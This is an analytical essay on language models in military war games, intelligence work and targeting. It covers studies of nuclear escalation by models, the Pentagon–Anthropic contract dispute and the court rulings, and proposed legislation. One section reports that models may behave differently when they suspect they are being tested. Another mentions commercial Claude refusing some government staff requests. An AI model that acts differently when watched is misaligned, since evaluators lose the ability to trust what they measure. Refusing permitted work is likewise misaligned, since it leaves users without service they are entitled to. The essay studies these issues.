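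| Study | What counted as nuclear use | How often | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Choosing a nuclear attack | Rarely | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | No nuclear option | Not applicable | Security experts |
| Elbaum and Panter | Choosing a nuclear action | About six times in ten runs, or never with the de-escalation prompt | None |
| Payne | Any action from 450 up, including two threats | 20 of 21 games | None |
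| League and Dawson | Use in free-form play | Only after one side received a goal | None |
| Touchent | Launching in the final round | 0 to 100 per cent of runs, by model and condition | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommending use of nuclear force | Under 2 per cent of escalation answers | None |
| Solopova and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Graduate students |

Only two of the studies had human players, and neither has results on nuclear use, so none of the studies can show that models are readier than people to use nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compared model-run crises with tabletop exercises and found that in both, nuclear use was most plausible when the stakes were critical but not existential. The comparison is suggestive, but the exercises were not a matched test.

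### When a model suspects a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and an invented nuclear war is probably one of the easiest tests to spot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, checks models' reasoning and answers for mentions of being tested. It warns in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life.

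*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether suspecting a test changes what a model does. Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but when researchers added or removed such thoughts in the reasoning of some open models, the answers hardly changed.

The distortion could make a model look more or less restrained in a crisis game than it would be in real use. A model might show restraint because it is being tested, or it might launch because it treats the scenario as a board game, where launching wins and nobody dies. Touchent's experience lends some support to the second possibility. Several models refused to answer when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once he presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Their launch rates may reflect how they play games more than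 how they would advise a government.

More realistic tests can make models less likely to show signs of knowing they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found such signs in GPT-5.2 roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In simulations of real use, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. Nobody has records of models advising leaders in a nuclear crisis, so researchers can't copy this method exactly. They could hide the nuclear question inside ordinary staff work, for example by asking a model to summarise forty overnight reports and then draft options for the morning meeting.

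### From playing to advising

No state has said it would let a model choose nuclear action, and seven have promised to keep humans in control. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He is concerned about models that advise human strategists, where any harm would come from biased advice.

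A biased model may leave out an option entirely. If it treats concessions the way Payne's players did, its proposals may not include a way to back down, and a tired staff may not notice. Inconsistency is a different risk. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who already wants to make one has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once in five tries, and doesn't have to mention the other answers.

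Staff will also want models to predict the enemy. In Payne's tournament, 11 per cent of GPT-5.2's forecasts were at least 200 points too low. On the hidden scale, 200 points separate a nuclear test meant as a warning from a limited nuclear strike. Gemini treated GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked. These forecasts were about other models, and human leaders may be easier or harder to predict.

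Advice can also be too restrained. GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played without a deadline against the other models, partly because they learned to exploit its restraint. A government whose adviser always counselled patience might be exploited in the same way, although that mistake would be far less serious than an unnecessary nuclear strike.

All this matters only if the people who receive the advice act on it. None of these experiments measured that.

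### What would make the evidence stronger

Human players should get the same briefings, menu and scoring as the models. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used players with at least ten years of national security experience, so it is possible to recruit suitable people. If experts playing under Payne's rules also used nuclear weapons in most games, the rules would be the likely cause. About 20 games with each group would probably be enough to distinguish a rate of 95 per cent from one of 50. Distinguishing 4 per cent from 2, which is the scale of Jensen and colleagues' results, would take more than 1,000 answers from each group.

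The scenarios should change one thing at a time. *The Prompt War* (2025) shows how to do this with an experiment on military intervention. Only a few details of the text varied, such as whether 65 or 25 per cent of the public supported the action, and each version was put to the AI 100 times. Running each of Payne's seven scenarios with and without a deadline, with three pairings of models and 20 repeats, would take 840 games, 40 times as many as the original tournament. Human players could not reasonably be asked to play that many, but software could. Researchers would have to repeat the work for new models, because all these results come from models that their makers have since replaced.

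The most useful experiment would test how a model's advice changes people's decisions. Kahn and colleagues' aircraft test, in which people answered, saw advice and could then change their answers, would be a good template. Officers would read a crisis briefing and commit to a recommendation. They would then see a model's advice, randomly slanted by the researchers towards a threat or restraint, and make a final choice. Another group would see the same advice attributed to a human analyst. If final choices barely changed, biased models would be less worrying than the headlines suggest. If officers shifted towards nuclear threats, or stopped proposing ways out of the crisis that they had thought of themselves, that would be much better evidence of danger than any number of simulations played only by models.

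Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game run with language models should inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the use is safe. He is particularly worried about open-ended games, where a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens next. Until such a case exists, he would use these games only to look for failures in the models. That rule is sensible for crisis advice, where a mistake could be irreversible, but it seems stricter than necessary for a classroom exercise whose players know that a machine wrote the story.

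## Where generative AI is barred from targeting and where it is used

No public US rule appears to bar generative AI specifically from targeting. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons regardless of the software they run, and the promises about nuclear weapons cover AI or automation in general. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. Officials may have set stricter rules in secret, since NSPM-11 ordered a classified annex. The public limits written specifically for language models come mostly from the companies that supply the models, and they leave most targeting work unrestricted.

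### From intelligence summary to launch order

The table shows what was publicly known about each function in early December 2026. S. 4656 is a Senate bill introduced in June.

| Function | Generative AI | Public limits |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | In use | None found |
| Finding targets | No confirmed use, since Maven relies on computer vision | None found |
| Ranking targets | An official says it might be used | None found; S. 4656 would require senior approval |
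| Matching weapons to targets | Advertised by a supplier | None found; S. 4656 would require senior approval |
| Approving strikes | No public report of use | Officials' assurances and some suppliers' contracts |
| Nuclear planning | No public report of use in choosing targets | A promise to other governments; S. 4656 would ban AI target selection |
| Nuclear launch | No public report of use | Section 1638, which calls for human action, and promises to other governments |

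The strongest evidence of actual use is for intelligence work. Anthropic has said that national security agencies use its Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. According to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of replacing the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). None of this shows how directly the models were involved in targeting, if at all, since "intelligence analysis" could mean translating a shipping form or judging whether a building is a barracks.

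The clearest public example of a language model matching weapons to targets is still the 2024 advertisement in which Scale AI's chatbot suggested bombs for a building. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how decision-support software could help an artillery staff, for example by suggesting which units are best placed to attack a threat. They also propose using such software to plan daily air missions, a process that now takes 72 hours and includes choosing weapons and allocating aircraft. But these systems combine several kinds of AI, so the proposal doesn't depend on a language model.

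Nobody has publicly reported a language model approving a strike. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other leading general-purpose model in an autonomous weapon. Admiral Cooper's assurance about human decisions has no legal force.

The agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, but doesn't choose their targets, has used generative AI in its work. Generative AI is not publicly known to have been used in nuclear targeting. In March 2026 the agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

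### Chatbots and Maven

In March 2026 a Pentagon official told MIT Technology Review how a chatbot might rank targets. According to an excerpt in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), staff might enter a list of possible targets into a generative AI system that the Pentagon was fielding for classified work. They could then question the system, and it might recommend which targets to strike first, but people would vet its recommendations.

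The official was describing a possibility, so this isn't evidence that anyone has chosen a target this way. But it shows that someone in the Pentagon considered the use acceptable while the department was under scrutiny for the strike on the school in Minab.

Vetting works less well for a ranking than for a single target. Suppose the chatbot ranks 40 targets and the staff have time to check only the first ten properly. A careful officer may catch a bakery ranked third, but nobody will look at the most dangerous rocket launcher in time if it is ranked 37th. The chatbot therefore influences the review even when officers reject some of its suggestions, because its ranking determines which targets they check carefully.

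daily.dev's *Defense official reveals how AI chatbots could be used for targeting decisions*, a summary of the same article, describes the idea as a conversational layer on top of Maven. Maven's computer vision would still find objects in drone footage, and the language model would answer questions about them. In that arrangement, the model's weak eyesight would matter less than its sensitivity to wording and its habit of filling gaps.

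How far this has already happened is unclear. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story from May, says the full extent of Claude's deployment in AI targeting "isn't public". That wording implies some deployment, but doesn't show whether Claude ranked targets, drafted descriptions of them or did something less direct. By early 2026, all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, had licences for Maven. A new language model in Maven could therefore reach many staffs quickly, although a licence doesn't show that a command uses such a model.

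The Pentagon began testing replacements for Claude in early March. Bloomberg reported that the tests would show which models 25 "power users" liked best. Users may prefer a model because it is quick and confident, so their preference is weak evidence of how often it misplaces a launcher. The U.S. District Court found that the department and cloud companies also compare a new Claude model's answers with baselines and human responses before approving it. No error rate for ranking targets appears to be public.

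### Anthropic's two limits

In March 2025, Anthropic began supplying the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work. The terms allowed uses that Anthropic denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for chatbots. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop those two restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request a general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

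Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had different reasons for the two refusals. In emails to the Pentagon, he argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. That objection could stop applying as models improve. He objected to mass surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

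Neither limit would have stopped an officer from asking Claude to rank 40 targets and then approving each strike. Because a human approved each one, the attack would not have been autonomous in the usual sense. In targeting, the company refused only to support attacks without human approval, although the dispute is often described as a fight over AI in targeting as a whole.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to provide what national security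 requires. These threats are inconsistent because they treat the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company and formally designated it a supply chain risk on March 3.

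Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and accused the company of demanding an approval role in operational decisions. That accusation referred to a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to a limit. A commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier for an exception during a battle.

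The fear of sabotage was less well supported. The government did not dispute that once a model runs on military systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down, or read what users type. A milder precedent came in 2025, when staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of their requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Claude Gov has no monitoring tool that can block an answer. But the incident shows why an army would want to know in advance what a model will refuse to do.

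The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than their dispute suggests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But the Pentagon refused to let a supplier bind it to that position. Parnell's statement is also weaker than Anthropic's limit, because launching a drone counts as human involvement even if the person has no further contact with it.

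### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27 on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She cited an email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. She also wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier.

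The federal appeals court in Washington handled the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

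On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

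Both decisions can stand because they rest on different laws. Unless a higher court changes either one, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the government acted illegally when it tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. The Pentagon has not excluded Anthropic entirely, since its National Security Agency was deploying the company's newer Mythos model by April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

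The judges in both cases had to decide whether the government could treat Anthropic as it did, not what language models may do in targeting. Whichever side finally wins, the next contract could still allow or forbid the same uses.

### What other suppliers allow

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the agreement permits lawful purposes but keeps limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions without human involvement. On paper, these limits cover the two subjects Anthropic cared about and add a third. Their effect depends heavily on the exact wording, because a limit that forbids only what the law already forbids adds nothing to "any lawful use", while a stricter one would give OpenAI some of the power the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic.

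The companies also differ in how they can enforce their terms. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual, since it couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model. OpenAI says it also has technical safeguards, because it keeps control of its safety systems and provides its models through the cloud instead of installing them on weapons or other devices. In an internal memo quoted by the U.S. District Court, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", but he was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost its place.

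If a model is available only through the cloud, a drone that has lost its radio link can't use it to pick a target on its own. But this restriction doesn't stop an officer at a headquarters with a good connection from asking the model to rank targets.

OpenAI's safeguards may also be hard to reconcile with NSPM-11, which denies suppliers the power to disable or degrade AI that troops depend on. If OpenAI's safety systems can block a request during an operation, OpenAI has something closer to a technical veto than Anthropic had. If they can't, OpenAI depends on its contract, as Anthropic did. The Pentagon might accept a block it had approved in advance, which would make the safeguard a joint rule rather than OpenAI's alone.

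It is even less clear what the limits mean for ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil. NOTUS notes that it was unclear from the announcement whether the same restrictions apply, or whether the advertised "planning" includes targeting. A Pentagon official answered only that tools on the platform are certified for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. That would keep most target files off the platform for now. In a statement to DefenseScoop, OpenAI's head of government business promised "meaningful human judgment" for high-stakes decisions, without saying how much. More than a million people were already using GenAI.mil in February, when Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* that ChatGPT would join it.

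Elon Musk's xAI has also agreed to classified military use of its models, and Google won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It is not clear what limits, if any, xAI and Google have kept. The January policy pushes all of these companies towards accepting "any lawful use" of their models. Directive 3000.09 already permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a supplier that accepts the clause without exceptions also accepts the use of its models in those weapons.

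### Choosing nuclear targets

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on June 2, 2026. The bill would forbid the Pentagon from using AI for "the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or for executing a launch or detonation. The ban would cover every kind of AI, including old image classifiers as well as chatbots.

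Other proposals cover only the launch decision. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, describes a March bill meant to ensure that "a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons". Eight days after Gillibrand's bill appeared, the Senate Armed Services Committee added a clause to its defence bill that likewise covers only the decision to launch or detonate.

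A launch ban does not cover how targets are selected. Suppose a planner gives a program 600 possible sites and asks for the best 40. The program leaves out a remote command bunker and includes a rail depot on the edge of a city. Officers glance at the list and build a strike option from it. In a crisis a year later, the president chooses that option and crews launch the missiles. Nobody has broken the ban, because people decided to launch and carried out the order. Yet no one actually decided to hit the depot instead of the bunker, a choice that could change the death toll by several hundred thousand.

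The ban in Gillibrand's bill would cover the planner's request if "selection" has its ordinary meaning, but the bill doesn't define the word. Another section allows AI to support "analysis, prioritization, recommendations" as long as it doesn't replace accountable human judgment. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the program only recommended 40 sites and that the officers selected them. The ban probably still applies, because it forbids using AI for the selection, whoever signs the list, and courts usually let a specific rule override a general one. But the bill also lists AI for nuclear target selection among the uses that a senior official can approve, which contradicts an absolute ban. Congress would do well to remove the contradiction.

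The bill also exempts from its bans the use of AI to identify or warn of a specific, credible threat to American forces or bases. Software could therefore still report that a missile launcher was preparing to fire at an American airfield, even if planners might want to strike that launcher with a nuclear weapon. The exception is sensible for missile warning, but it leaves little difference between reporting a threat and proposing a target.

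The provisions would restrict AI in conventional targeting rather than ban it. Before the Pentagon could deploy AI that recommends targets or combines intelligence for lethal strikes, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review. The Pentagon would have to keep logs, name the people accountable for decisions, and tell Congress 15 days before the first deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Suppliers of the most important models would have to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour within seven days. The provisions would cover the chatbot that the official described in March, which would need no comparable review under Directive 3000.09 because it isn't a weapon.

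### Who should draw the lines

The argument for letting companies set limits on how their models are used is that they know the models best. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that his proposals reflected how Claude behaves and where it fails, and were not an attempt to second-guess military expertise. For example, a developer that has seen its model miscount objects in a thousand photographs knows about a weakness that a military officer would not. Employees of OpenAI and Google shared Anthropic's concern and, in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it.

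The main argument against limits set by companies is about democracy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, says that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument has some merit, since another company might use the same power to help the side it favoured in a war.

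In practice, a limit that only one of four suppliers keeps mostly changes who gets the contract. The Pentagon started testing other models within days of dropping Anthropic. A refusal can still cause a delay if the rival models are worse, but the leading companies' models rarely differ much in quality for long.

Commanders know the battlefield, answer to the president, and can quickly change a rule that turns out to be foolish. But they are also under the most pressure to go faster. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) cites a claim in The Economist that American engineers expect targeting systems to go from 400 targets to 5,000, a pace "beyond human scope". If each target took ten minutes to review, the total review time would rise from 67 hours to 833. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports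 that critics raised the same worry at a hearing in Washington in September.

A "lawful use" standard still leaves much of the decision to the Pentagon, because its policy determines much of what is permitted. Congress can bind every supplier and every defense secretary. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, argues that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails" and that Congress must set clear rules now. The Pentagon must already tell Congress within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and must report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

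Congress is slow, however, and suppliers now replace their models every few months. A statute that named a technology or an acceptable hallucination rate would be out of date before the regulations were finished. S. 4656 mostly avoids this by regulating functions, such as selecting a nuclear target, which will mean roughly the same thing in ten years. A statute seems the right place for a few limits that shouldn't change when a contract expires or a secretary resigns. Commanders can set narrower rules for each operation. Companies should tell their customers what the models get wrong, and should be free to decline work without the government trying to ruin them.

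### The summary behind the target

Even if a ban kept AI out of target selection entirely, planners would still read intelligence that AI had helped write. For example, if S. 4656 were law, an analyst in a regional headquarters who has no connection to nuclear weapons could still ask a chatbot to summarize 200 reports on rail traffic. One report might mention a train that *could have* carried missile launchers to a depot, and the chatbot might write that it did. If two other offices copied that sentence into their own reports, a nuclear planner working without AI could find three reports of launchers at the depot some months later and add the depot to the target list.

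Nobody has broken the law, because a person selected the target. The planner was careful and wanted three sources before acting, but all three came from one sentence, so they were no more independent than two sensors that share software. Many people also handled the false report about a Chinese ship before somebody found the mistake.

Small error rates add up over a large file. If 2 per cent of summaries contain a serious mistake and the file on one target draws on 30 summaries, the chance that at least one of them has one is about 45 per cent, assuming the mistakes are independent. Most of those errors wouldn't change the decision, but a planner who has only the summaries can't tell which ones would.

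A ban on using AI in anything that might inform nuclear targeting would be as hard to apply as the broad promise about informing decisions, because the analyst couldn't have known where the rail summary would end up. Labelling AI-written text would help a little, but labels tend to get lost when people copy a sentence into a new document.

The duty would work better if it fell on the planner, who knows the target is nuclear. Before adding a site, the planner would open the original intercept, photograph or report behind each fact that justifies it, and check whether reports that seem to agree have the same origin. S. 4656 provides part of what this needs by requiring logs and access to the information behind important outputs, "to the extent technically feasible". But those requirements apply only to high-consequence uses, which might not include summarizing rail traffic.

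Tracing every claim in a prepared plan would require little besides staff time, since planners work on these plans for months. In a crisis, with launchers moving and aim points changing by the hour, there may be no time to trace everything. The planner could then mark a claim as untraced and keep that mark attached to the target all the way up to the president, who could see which strike options rest on unchecked claims.
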